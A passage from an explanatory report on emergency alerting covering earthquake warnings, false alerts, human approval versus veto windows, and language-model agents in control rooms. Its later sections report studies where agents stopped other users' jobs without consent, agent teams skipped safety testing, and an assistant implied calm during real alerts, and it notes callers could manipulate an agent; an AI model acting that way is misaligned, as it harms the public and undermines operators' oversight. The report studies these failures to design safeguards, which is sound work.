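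Operators temporarily disconnected some of the Nevada stations while they investigated. This was a sensible fallback, though it presumably slowed the detection of real earthquakes there. In January 2026 USGS said it was still changing how the software recognises false triggers, and that the changes must not slow the alerts. It has not said whether it will require readings from stations on separate data links. Such a rule would address the shared fault directly, but could delay alerts by seconds where stations are sparse. The system already took 16.3 seconds to issue its first message for the real Nevada earthquake of December 2024. USGS and the Nevada laboratory are planning to extend ShakeAlert to the state, according to Nevada Today's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026).

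### Stopping trains in southern California

Metrolink, the commuter railway around Los Angeles, connects ShakeAlert to Positive Train Control, the safety system that can brake a train if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. Software compares the predicted shaking with each train's position, then alerts the crew, slows the train or stops it. The link has been fully in service since 2023, and a state grant of $4.8 million helped pay for it.

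On 14 April 2025 a magnitude-5.2 earthquake struck near Julian, in San Diego County. The system stopped three trains on the San Bernardino Line, the first time it had stopped any train completely, according to Metrolink's *Safety Innovation* (2025). Trains on three other lines received either information or an order to slow down.

The event shows that the connection works on real trains, but not that the braking prevented an accident, because an earthquake of that size rarely threatens track more than 100 kilometres away. Metrolink doesn't give its braking threshold or say how strong the shaking was at the three trains, so outsiders can't judge whether it set the threshold well.

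A warning too short for a person to use can still help a train, provided that nobody has to approve the braking. A train travelling at 125 kilometres an hour that slows by 3.6 kilometres an hour every second will be down to 89 kilometres an hour after 10 seconds, having lost about half its kinetic energy. After 30 seconds it will be down to 17 kilometres an hour.

### Japan's trains and public warnings

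Japan has stopped trains automatically during earthquakes for decades. Seismometers beside the high-speed lines and along the coast can cut power to the track, which triggers the trains' emergency brakes. The system is fail-safe because an ordinary power cut also stops the trains.

No bullet train carrying passengers derailed in the Tohoku earthquake of March 2011, although an empty one on a test run did. A warning can't protect a train close to the source. In 2004 a bullet train derailed at about 200 kilometres an hour near the epicentre of an earthquake in Niigata, and in 2022 an earthquake off Fukushima derailed another in Miyagi after its emergency brakes had come on. Nobody died in either derailment. After 2004, Japanese railways also fitted guides and guards that keep a derailed train close to the track whether or not the warning arrives in time.

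The Japan Meteorological Agency has sent public earthquake warnings since 2007. Its worst error was in 2011, when it estimated the Tohoku earthquake at about magnitude 8.0 instead of 9.1. The earthquake released roughly 45 times as much energy as that estimate implied. The Congressional Research Service blames the underestimate on a lack of seismic data near the source and the absence of satellite positioning data, which ShakeAlert has used since 2024. The public warning covered the north-east but not the Tokyo region, where the shaking was also severe.

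Japan has had false alerts too. In August 2013, a tiny earthquake in Wakayama coincided with electrical noise from a seabed sensor, and the system predicted a magnitude of 7.8. Warnings went to 34 prefectures, and bullet trains stopped. In January 2018, the system treated two small earthquakes, hundreds of kilometres apart, as one large one. Since 2018, the agency has also used a method that predicts shaking from what nearby stations have already measured, without first estimating the earthquake's location and size. This method works better for very large or simultaneous earthquakes, but it gives less warning because the shaking must already have reached a nearby station.

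### Phones as earthquake sensors

Google's Android system passes on ShakeAlert messages in California, Oregon and Washington. In most other places where it operates, it detects earthquakes with the phones themselves. When a stationary phone senses shaking, it sends a signal and its rough location to a server, which looks for many phones shaking in a pattern that fits an earthquake. This gives some warning to countries without a costly sensor network, and Google has extended it to the rest of the United States. In slides for California officials, Google describes the service as a supplement, "not a substitute" for government systems.

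In a 2025 article in *Science*, Google researchers and their academic colleagues reported three false alerts among 1,279 events up to March 2024. Thunderstorms caused two of them, and the third came from a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once. Thousands of phones can therefore be wrong at the same time for the same reason, much as the three Nevada stations were. In February 2025 Google apologised for another false alert, which woke people in Brazil, and switched the service off there while it investigated.

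The most serious known failure of Google's earthquake alert system came in February 2023, when it badly underestimated the shaking from a magnitude-7.8 earthquake in Turkey. Google told the BBC two years later that it had sent only 469 of its loud "take action" alerts, although about ten million people were close enough to need one. The earthquake struck at 4:17 a.m., and about half a million people received only the quiet notification, which doesn't override a phone's silent setting. Google's researchers later changed the software and reran it on the same earthquake, and found that the new version would have sent the loud alert to ten million phones.

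## Handling alerts that wait for a person's approval

An earthquake leaves no time to approve a warning, but a flood or wildfire often does. Whether an agency can wait for approval depends on how much time is left after allowing for detection, delivery of the alert, and evacuation. Suppose a flood will reach a riverside campsite 60 minutes after the water upstream passes the trigger level. The campers need 35 minutes to reach high ground, and an alert takes 5 minutes to reach their phones. That leaves 20 minutes to detect the flood and approve the alert.

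Detection alone can take more than 20 minutes. River gauges in Kerr County, Texas, send a reading every 15 minutes, and each reading arrives 6 to 7 minutes late, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). If the water passes the trigger level just after a reading, forecasters may not know for 22 minutes. On average they would know after about 14, which leaves 6 of the 20 minutes for approval. An official at a desk can approve an alert in that time, but one asleep at home probably can't. A gauge that reported every 5 minutes would leave about 11 minutes.

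In the four cases below, alerts were late, wrong, or both. The delays and errors mostly had different causes and remedies.

### Hawaii, January 2018

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gave a timeline to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and phone networks. At 8:05 a.m. a supervisor at the state's emergency agency began an unannounced drill by playing a recording to three warning officers. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the words "this is not a drill".

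The officer at the alert terminal reported hearing only the second phrase. At 8:07 the officer chose the live missile alert from a menu that also listed test messages, then clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. The FCC accepted in its final report that the officer believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

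The click was a form of human approval, but a person who already believes a missile is coming will confirm the alert. The other officers in the room knew it was a drill, so a rule requiring one of them to agree would probably have stopped the alert within seconds. Fowlkes (2018) told Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that Hawaii has since required two officers to sign off on every test and alert.

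The recording would not have triggered an automatic alert fed directly by military sensors. But with such a system, a single sensor fault could have frightened a whole state, so requiring a second person to approve each alert is the better remedy here.

### Valencia, October 2024

Flash floods killed more than 220 people in the Spanish province of Valencia on 29 October 2024. The regional government sent its phone alert at 20:11. Much of what is known about the delay comes from press reports of testimony to an investigating judge.

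| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17:00 | The emergency committee is called together |
| About 17:10 and 17:38 | Jorge Suárez, a senior emergency official, proposes a phone alert |
| 17:45 | Suárez has a draft text |
| 17:00 to 18:00 | The emergency phone line receives 2,438 calls |
| 18:00 | The Poyo ravine is overflowing |
| 18:36 | The decision is made to send an alert, mainly because of the Forata dam |
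| 18:43 | The river authority emails a warning about the ravine |
| About 19:00 | Pictures and calls from mayors make officials widen the alert area |
| 20:11 | The alert goes out |

These times come from La Marea (2025), Rallo's *Key Official in Dana Management on Pradas* (2025), and several reports in the Catalan newspaper Ara.

About three hours passed between the first proposal and the alert. Suárez testified that doubts about the wording, a video call with mayors, and changes to the Spanish and Valencian text delayed it. According to Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*, a technician testified that Salomé Pradas, the regional minister responsible for emergencies, had ordered that nothing go out until she authorised it. Pradas has denied responsibility for the delay. Ara also reported that overwhelmed technicians failed to tell their superiors about the ravine.

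Ara's *Salomé Pradas and the Fire Chief stopped the ES-Alert dispatch* reported that the early proposals covered places below the dam but left out those along the ravine. Faster approval alone would therefore not have solved the problem, and an automatic alert tied to the dam would have left out the same places.

An alert tied to the ravine's water readings, which were online in real time, could have gone out at about 18:00 if the government had settled the text in both languages and the list of towns beforehand. Two more hours of warning would probably have saved many lives, although some people were already in danger by 18:00.

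### Los Angeles, January 2025

At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning for the Kenneth Fire. Commanders at a fire choose the zones to warn, and staff in the county's emergency centre write and send the message. The staff entered the correct area, but the software failed to pass it to FEMA's alert system. The warning went to nearly ten million people, according to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Rep. Robert Garcia, 2025). Genasys, the company that makes the software, blamed a probable network disruption.

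Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that it knew of nothing on the screen that would have revealed the problem before the alert went out. A second approver would therefore have seen the same correct map and approved the alert. An automatic alert sent through the same software would have had the same problem.

The check has to come after approval and before release, when software can compare the area stored in the alert system with the area the sender chose. If the two areas differ, the software should hold the alert and notify the sender at once, because people near the fire still need it. Genasys has added a simpler safeguard that warns the sender when an alert is about to go to the whole county.

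Other evacuation warnings that week, for the Eaton and Palisades fires, came too late. An outside review blamed a lack of resources and outdated alert policies, according to the Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025). The two fires killed more than 30 people. Adding another layer of approval in response to the Kenneth error might have made such delays worse without preventing a similar error.

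### Kerr County, July 2025

The Texas flood of 4 July 2025 killed at least 135 people, 117 of them in Kerr County. The National Weather Service sent a warning to phones at 1:14 a.m., 106 minutes before the river at Hunt reached flood stage.

Kerrville, about nine miles downstream, got its first phone warning at 5:34, only 26 minutes before flooding. Forecasters had issued a river flood warning for the town two hours earlier, but the system doesn't send that type of warning to phones. Sending it to phones would have given the town more time than faster action by any official.

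The county's own response failed at several points. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), its emergency coordinator was ill and asleep, and the county judge, its chief executive, was asleep out of town. Forecasters began calling at about 3:38. They reached the sheriff's office at 4:32 and the coordinator at 6:19. Emergency dispatchers had 87 calls from the Hunt area in one hour, which cut off the forecasters' calls, according to The Kerr County Lead's *State emergency chief details Kerr County failures*.

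At 4:22 a firefighter asked for a local phone alert telling Hunt residents to find higher ground. A sergeant approved it one minute later, but the sheriff said it did not go out for about another 40 minutes. KSAT's *Flood timeline* (2025) found no record of any such alert before 5:34. Removing the approval step would have saved one minute. Two dispatchers were handling both the alert and calls from people trapped by the water.

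An automatic response to the 1:14 warning would have helped more. The county's emergency plan listed notifying the public and evacuating low ground as possible responses to a flash flood warning, but somebody had to be awake to start them. Software could have sent the local alert and kept ringing officials and their deputies until one answered. A trigger based on river level would have been less useful for the camps upstream, because the South Fork had no gauge above Hunt.

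Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the South Fork, lost 28 people. The Texas Legislature's *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) found that everyone had time to walk to higher ground between the 1:14 warning and about 3:00. The camp's written plan told campers to stay in their cabins and wait for instructions.

Only two flash flood warnings covered the camp during its summer seasons between October 2007 and 1 July 2025. A rule to move the hundreds of children at every warning would therefore have caused at most two needless moves in almost 18 years.

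The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Texas has since required sirens in the flood-prone areas that the disaster struck, but that bills to address the lack of training requirements for emergency coordinators failed. A siren can reach people who have no phone signal, but an automatic trigger or an official who is awake must still set it off.

### Why approval can fail as a check

When software proposes an alert, the approver may simply agree with it. The best experiments on this come from medicine and flight simulators, so the effects may be larger or smaller in an alert centre.

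In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent.

Training in AI may not solve this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 AI-trained doctors to receive chatbot advice that was either sound or contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Doctors given the flawed advice scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

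People with an automated aid are also more likely to miss events that it does not report. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without an aid caught 97 per cent of certain events, while students whose aid did not report those events caught 59 per cent. An official who has come to expect a prompt before every flood may be slow to act when none appears.

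Too many prompts make the problem worse. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that they were 30 per cent less likely to accept an electronic reminder with each additional one during the same visit. The study was observational, and busy visits differ from quiet ones in other ways, but an alert centre still has good reason to limit how often its software prompts people for a decision.

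People may also lose skills they no longer practise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of those performed before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 per cent of those performed afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

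An agency can reduce these problems by having the officer look at the raw readings and record a judgement before seeing the software's recommendation. This takes time, so it suits floods with hours of warning better than those with minutes. The agency can also insert wrong recommendations into drills and count how many its officers catch. It should run these drills on a system that cannot send a real alert, because Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 was sent during a drill.

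### Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

Officials often say that mistaken alerts make people trust later ones less. Fowlkes, an FCC bureau chief, told Congress that the Hawaii alert had damaged the credibility of later messages. Los Angeles officials said much the same about the Kenneth Fire error, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*. Neither Fowlkes nor the Los Angeles officials gave a measurement of how people responded to the next warning.

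The best data on false alarms and casualties come from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more.

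Survey findings conflict on whether false alarms make people less likely to protect themselves. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to do so, yet residents' estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found that a county's actual rate did not predict whether they took protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

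The casualty study measured the outcome that matters most, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as housing. The surveys covered behaviour more directly but relied on what people said they did. Together they suggest that false alarms may do some harm, though probably not enough to make most people ignore the next warning. An agency should account for that harm when it sets a trigger, but the evidence doesn't justify holding back a timely warning about a deadly flood.

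Some people may switch off alerts on their phones after a few irrelevant ones and then miss the next real warning. Targeting alerts accurately reduces this risk without delaying them.

### Approval, a veto window or automatic sending

Under a veto window, the software shows an officer the proposed alert and sends it after a set time unless she stops it. She can also press "send now", so the window is the longest possible delay.

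The next table uses invented figures to compare this with the alternatives. The example has 100 real emergencies and 100 false triggers. The officer responds in time 80 per cent of the time. When she does, she stops half of the false alerts and 5 per cent of the real ones.

| Design | Real alerts sent on time | False alerts sent |
|---|---|---|
| Officer must approve each alert | 76 | 40 |
| Software sends unless the officer vetoes | 96 | 60 |
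| Software sends at once | 100 | 100 |

Replacing approval with a veto window adds 20 timely alerts and 20 false ones, so it is worthwhile if a missing alert does more harm than a false one. Removing the veto adds another four timely alerts and another 40 false ones. That is worthwhile only if a missing alert does more than ten times as much harm as a false one, or if there is no time for a veto window.

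The result depends heavily on whether the officer answers in time. If she does so only 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because she is on call at home, 38 of the 100 real alerts go out when her approval is required, compared with 98 under a veto window. An agency can measure its response rate with unannounced calls at night.

The approval window has to fit within the time available after detection. In the campsite example, that time averaged 6 minutes, so a 5-minute window would usually fit but would sometimes be too long. The software could shorten the window when a reading arrives late, and send the alert immediately when no time remains for approval.

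Another option is to send alerts automatically only at the highest severity level and require approval for the rest. This limits false alerts, but severity often becomes clear late. In Kerr County, forecasters raised their warning to the "catastrophic" level at 4:03 a.m., about half an hour after the first deaths. An alert sent automatically only at that level would have come too late for many people.

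Severity labels can also lose their meaning. The local forecast office marked all its flash flood warnings as at least "considerable" because warnings at the lowest level aren't sent to phones. That was reasonable in a region prone to flash floods. But if a label determines whether an alert needs approval, staff have a reason to choose the higher one. A measured value, such as the water level or the time left before the flood arrives, is harder to inflate.

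For floods, a sensible default is a veto window, with the alert sent automatically if less time remains than the officer usually takes to respond. An evacuation order would still need an official's approval. Requiring approval is still better when there are hours to spare, or when a false alert could cause serious harm, as with a missile warning.

### Cancelling a wrong alert

Hawaii's emergency management agency cancelled its false missile alert after 5 minutes but took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. As Wiley explained, a cancellation tells equipment to stop repeating the message. It doesn't remove the alert from phones that have already received it or tell people they are safe.

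Most of the delay was avoidable. Staff didn't meet to discuss sending a correction through the alert system until 15 minutes after the cancellation. Once they reached the right person at FEMA, they agreed on the type of message in 45 seconds, but another 14 minutes passed between logging in to write the correction and sending it. Their agency now keeps a correction template ready.

Los Angeles County cancelled its alert in 2 minutes 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later. The two cases suggest the following procedure.

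1. The duty officer checks with a source other than the one that triggered the alert, and establishes whether the hazard, the area or the time is wrong.
2. The officer cancels the alert without needing a superior's permission, and suspends any automatic trigger involved.
3. The officer sends a prewritten correction through the same channels to everyone who received the alert. It gives the date and time, says which alert was wrong and names any places where people must still act.
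4. Colleagues tell emergency dispatchers, broadcasters and neighbouring agencies, then post the correction online. In Hawaii, calls from the public jammed the agency's lines, and the governor couldn't post sooner because he didn't know his Twitter password.
5. Staff watch for repeats. Some Los Angeles phones kept receiving old alerts for days. The county first suspected phone equipment that was regaining power, but Garcia's later report blamed technical faults such as network overload and long alert durations.
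6. The agency uses a backup system until it has tested a repair. Los Angeles relied on the state's alert system from 10 to 30 January.

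## Using language-model agents in emergency and control-room work

During the Valencia flood, more calls reached the emergency line in one hour than any official could follow. A language model could read a transcript of every call and detect that dozens mentioned the same ravine. A fixed rule could do this only if someone had predicted the words callers would use.

With tools, the model becomes an agent that can look up a river gauge, search a map or send a message, and it chooses which tool to use next. This makes it flexible but hard to test. Engineers can check the storm company's rule at 89 and 90 kilometres an hour and know what it will do at every other speed. A language model accepts any text and may answer the same text differently each time. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), a test of agents on grid stability, ran each model ten times for this reason. Completed runs consistently found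 which equipment any stabilising plan had to include, but the paper still suggests fixed planners and checks on tool use when results must be repeatable.

The limits on a language-model agent should apply to the tools it may use and the requests that other software will accept from it. An organisation can list these, but nobody can list in advance everything the model will do.

### What is on sale and what is in use

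In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a survey by the research institute RAND, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) found 1,179 AI products from 717 companies. They sorted emergency work into 45 areas, from damage assessment to managing volunteers, and found at least nine products for each. Only a quarter of the products were built for emergency management, and nearly half were general products that might be useful.

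In alerting and evacuation, AI mostly detects hazards, predicts how they will spread, drafts and translates messages, and plans routes. Delivering alerts, issuing orders and moving people remain "largely rules-based or human-driven". Some platforms for emergency operations centres now include assistants that summarise incident records, write situation reports and answer questions.

The survey relied mainly on public information, so it shows what products companies offer but doesn't measure how well they work. Jensen and colleagues say research is still needed on whether language models can support emergency tasks effectively. Utilities seem further along in adopting AI than emergency offices, but they use it mainly for administration and communication. Most products need a continuous internet connection, which a disaster can cut, and 68 per cent of the companies don't advertise round-the-clock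 technical help.

The practitioners who spoke to Greenberg and Anderson identified 40 possible uses for AI. They particularly hoped it would reduce paperwork, such as grants and budgets, but they doubted its accuracy and worried about losing oversight and weakening human judgement.

Most of these uses are drafting and summarising, which carry less risk than acting because a person can correct a bad draft before it does harm. A bad summary is harder to catch, because if it omits the only call from a campsite, the officer may never learn that anyone is there. Each statement in a summary should link to the original report, and the officer should be able to see which reports were left out.

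### Tests on grid and disaster tasks

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) provides the clearest scores. It gave agents 41 kinds of engineering task, such as calculating fault currents, setting protective relays and restoring supply. A program recalculated each answer. An answer as good as the reference solution scored 1, and one that broke a physical or operating limit scored 0.

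| Model | With its maker's software | With OpenCode | With Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | – | – |
| Composer 2.5 | 0.97 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (free version) | – | 0.95 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | – | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | – | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | – | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The top three did at least as well on freshly generated cases, scoring from 0.97 to 1.00, so they had probably not just memorised the published ones. OpenCode and Aider are programs that give a model its tools and instructions, and switching from one to the other lowered GLM-4.6's score by a third of a point. A utility should therefore test the whole agent it plans to install, especially if it chooses a cheaper model or one it can run on its own computers to protect grid data. Errors in this group included a fault current a thousand times too small and battery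 schedules that broke charging limits.

These were small, self-contained problems, and each agent had one attempt. No agent had to run a live grid or use professional simulation software. The test's checking program also had a fault. In one case, all three leading agents correctly identified the same damaged section of line, but the program marked them wrong. The reference solution had not exposed the error because it used the same faulty code. A utility that puts a separate checker between an agent and its equipment should verify some of the checker's answers by hand.

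*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) comes closer to control-room work. Agents use a limited number of checks to search a standard test grid for pairs of failures that would overload it. The agents differed in whether they found the worst pair, wasted checks on duplicates, formally submitted an answer, and supported it with evidence.

Tests on disaster work give less reason for confidence. In one damage-assessment task from *GeoDisaster* (2026), a team of agents couldn't open the evidence it needed. After extra training it could, but it ranked places by the number of damaged buildings when the task called for the area those buildings covered. *DisasterBench* (2026), which tests how models plan a disaster response, warns against treating its results as evidence that AI can manage disasters reliably.

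### A comparison with people

A Cranfield University study found that an AI system was right 88 per cent of the time on disaster decisions, compared with 63 per cent for people (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, *Structured AI decision-making in disaster management*, *Scientific Reports*, 2025). The system used image and text classifiers to estimate how likely each answer was, and a second program that had learned by trial and error when to accept those estimates. The study didn't test a language model.

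In each scenario, the system or person made five decisions: whether a social media post was relevant to a disaster, what kind of help it concerned, and how severe the damage looked in the post, in a satellite image and in a drone image. The 61 participants were 12 people involved in managing rescue or relief, 30 volunteers and 19 disaster victims. The rescue and relief group scored 65 per cent, about the same as the victims.

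The participants didn't see the classifiers' estimates. Always choosing the classifiers' most likely answer scored 82 per cent, so the classifiers account for about 19 points of the 25-point gap between the AI system and the participants. The classifiers had also trained on thousands of examples from the same collections, while the participants had a short practice session. Dcruz and colleagues report a perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 test scenarios but an average score of 1.4, and these figures are hard to reconcile.

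The study shows that trained software can sort familiar kinds of posts and pictures more accurately than people with little practice, which would help an office with thousands of reports to read. It can't show that the software would manage a disaster better, because each step used a randomly chosen record. No single disaster unfolded, and nobody had to divide scarce crews or deal with the results of an earlier mistake.

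### Guessing when data are missing

An agent that can't reach its data may still produce a confident answer. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested this with a weather assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, replaying 69 cases in which the US National Weather Service had an alert in force and 32 in which it had none.

| What the model had | Implied calm during a real alert | Raised some alarm when there was no alert |
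|---|---|---|
| No alert data | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 |
| No alert data, but an instruction to say so | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 |
| Alert data | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 |
| Alert data and the product's full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 |

Without alert data, the model gave both false reassurance and needless alarms. Telling it to admit that it couldn't see alerts didn't help; the count rose from 26 to 31, which could be chance. Giving it the alert data ended the false reassurance but not the needless alarms, though nearly all of those were now minor. Adding one sentence on what to do when no alert was in force cut the needless alarms from 28 to 10.

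The full product returned nothing in three more alert cases, probably because the answers to them nearly filled its length limit. An emergency office has to treat a missing answer as a fault, as it would a lost weather feed.

Fadurudeen built the assistant and judged its answers himself, and his October sample contained no alerts at the highest severity, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. His main recommendation is still sound: a system should distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked". It should also check whether an alert is labelled as a test. Ten tsunami warnings in an early version of his data were test messages, which the assistant had no filter to exclude.

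### Teams that check less

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that teams of agents often checked less than a single agent, even though team members could catch one another's mistakes. In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said that a missed case would be fatal, and asked for software that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The agents could not meet both targets, so they had to put either safety or cost first.

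Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task are therefore a poor predictor of how a team of its agents will behave on another.

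In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, so they found fewer of its failures. They were also less likely to fix the failures they found. These differences statistically explained 84 per cent of the gap. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of it.

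The experiments used only Claude models writing software, but the same gap could easily appear in an alert centre. If one agent reads gauges, another reads calls and a third drafts the message, each may do its part well while none checks that the alert covers the campsite. One agent or fixed program should check the complete alert against the original reports.

### Separate agents and shared resources

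Agents can also share resources poorly when each serves a different user. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave agents a limited computing budget to divide among researchers whose jobs differed in importance. With Claude Opus 5, one agent serving everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they couldn't.

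Larger groups of agents often stalled. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times in each run.

Another of their tests resembles emergency dispatch. Agents had to fit urgent patients into a full clinic calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a single agent. In 80 per cent of the failures, some agent had all the facts by the end, but no agent had booked the patient in time.

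Clear rules solved most of this problem. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller, and book before ending the call. Success across all the clinic cases rose from about 70 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent.

Utilities that share a pool of repair crews could use a single agent as the shared coordinator described earlier, but they would have to trust it and plan for its failure. If they keep separate agents, every agent needs the same written priority rule.

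Identical agents may also all make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents with eight jobs to complete. Groups using a model called Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. They completed 7.25 when each agent received a different number and 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Different numbers also helped Gemini, but not Haiku. A crew pool could try giving each utility's agent a different place in the queue.

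### A flood alert with a limited role for the model

In this invented example, a county automatically sends a flood alert when its river gauge reads 4 metres. The county adds an agent that reads emergency calls and public posts, because people may see floodwater before the gauge reads 4 metres. The agent can propose an alert but can't send one.

At 2:04 a.m. a caller reports water coming into the tents at Mill Lane. At 2:08 another says the footbridge has gone. Somebody posts a three-year-old picture of a flooded road. At 2:10 the agent proposes a flood alert for zone 7, using prepared message 2, "Flood water is rising at Mill Lane. Move to higher ground now." It cites both calls and the picture.

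A separate checker, which contains no AI, then does the following.

1. It confirms that the hazard, zone and message are on the county's lists. It rejects any new wording.
2. It finds both calls in the phone system and confirms that they came from different phones in zone 7 within the past 20 minutes. It ignores the picture because it can't verify the place or date.
3. It reads the gauge itself. The level must be at least 3 metres and rising, and the reading less than 15 minutes old. The river is at 3.2 metres, up from 2.7.
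4. It adds zone 8, which officials have already marked as next downstream. No alert may cover more than three zones.
5. It confirms that none of the evidence carries a test label and that the same alert hasn't just gone out.
6. It shows the alert to the duty officer, who has three minutes to stop it.

The officer doesn't object, and the alert goes out at 2:13. The river reaches 4 metres at 2:40, so the agent has given people 27 more minutes.

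The checker can't determine whether the callers were describing a flood, and searching the transcripts for certain words wouldn't settle it. When Fadurudeen tried to detect false reassurance by matching text, the program missed 53 of the 57 cases he found by reading. The independent evidence has to come from the river gauge. If a water main bursts and nine people report water in the street, the agent may propose a flood alert, but the checker will reject it because the river is low and pass the calls to the officer, who can ring the water company.

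If the gauge fails, the system should phone the officer and show "river level not checked" on the officer's screen, whatever the agent has written about the river.

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Which reports describe the same event | The model |
| Which hazard, zone and prepared message to propose | The model |
| Which unclear reports to show the officer first | The model |
| Whether the evidence is sufficient | The checker, using the county's written rules |
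| Which other zones to include | The checker, using a map drawn by officials |
| What the message says | Officials, in advance |
| Whether to stop the alert | The duty officer |
| Whether to send an alert at 4 metres | A fixed rule that the model can't delay or cancel |

The agent reads messages from strangers, so someone could write one to manipulate it. Even then, the agent could send only a prepared message to at most three zones, and only when the river was already high and two phones in the area had called.

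These limits also prevent the agent from warning the public on its own about anything the county hasn't prepared a message for, although handling the unexpected was a reason for using a language model. If the flood lifts a chemical tank off its base, no prepared message will fit. The model can draft a new one in seconds, but an officer has to check and approve it before it goes out.

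## Estimating how often the automation will fail

The county's automatic flood alert goes out at 4 metres only if the gauge, phone line, software and alert system all work that night. Failure on demand means failing to act correctly on an occasion when action is needed. Engineers express it as a share of those occasions because time in service is a poor guide to how often a system will fail when needed. For example, a siren that is in service for ten years and stays silent in its only flood has a failure rate of 100%.

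Forecast calibration, covered earlier, doesn't account for equipment failure. Suppose a trigger catches nine floods in ten, and the equipment behind it works 99 times in 100. The town then gets a warning in about 89 floods out of 100. Equipment that works 999 times in 1,000 would add less than one warning per 100 floods, so the town should estimate both figures before it pays to improve either.

### Why a clean record proves little

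Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of demands, and the outcome of one demand doesn't affect the next. The chance that it handles a single demand without failing is 1 − p, and the chance that it handles n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 in 100, the operator needs a record that a worse system would seldom produce. A system that fails exactly 1 time in 100 should have no more than a 5 per cent chance of matching it:

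0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

Demands come in whole numbers, so the operator needs 299 without a failure. The same sum gives the other rows below.

| Failure rate to rule out | Demands needed without a failure | Time at one demand a decade | Time at ten demands a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 290 years | 3 years |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 590 years | 6 years |
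| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2,990 years | 30 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 29,950 years | 300 years |

If the system fails once, the operator needs 473 demands in total to support the 1 in 100 claim. If engineers change the software to fix the fault, they strictly have a new system and should restart the count.

The calculation also assumes that the recorded demands resemble those where a failure would matter most. For example, a floodgate that has closed 299 times out of 299 in calm weather may still jam in a gale.

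### The barrier at Rotterdam

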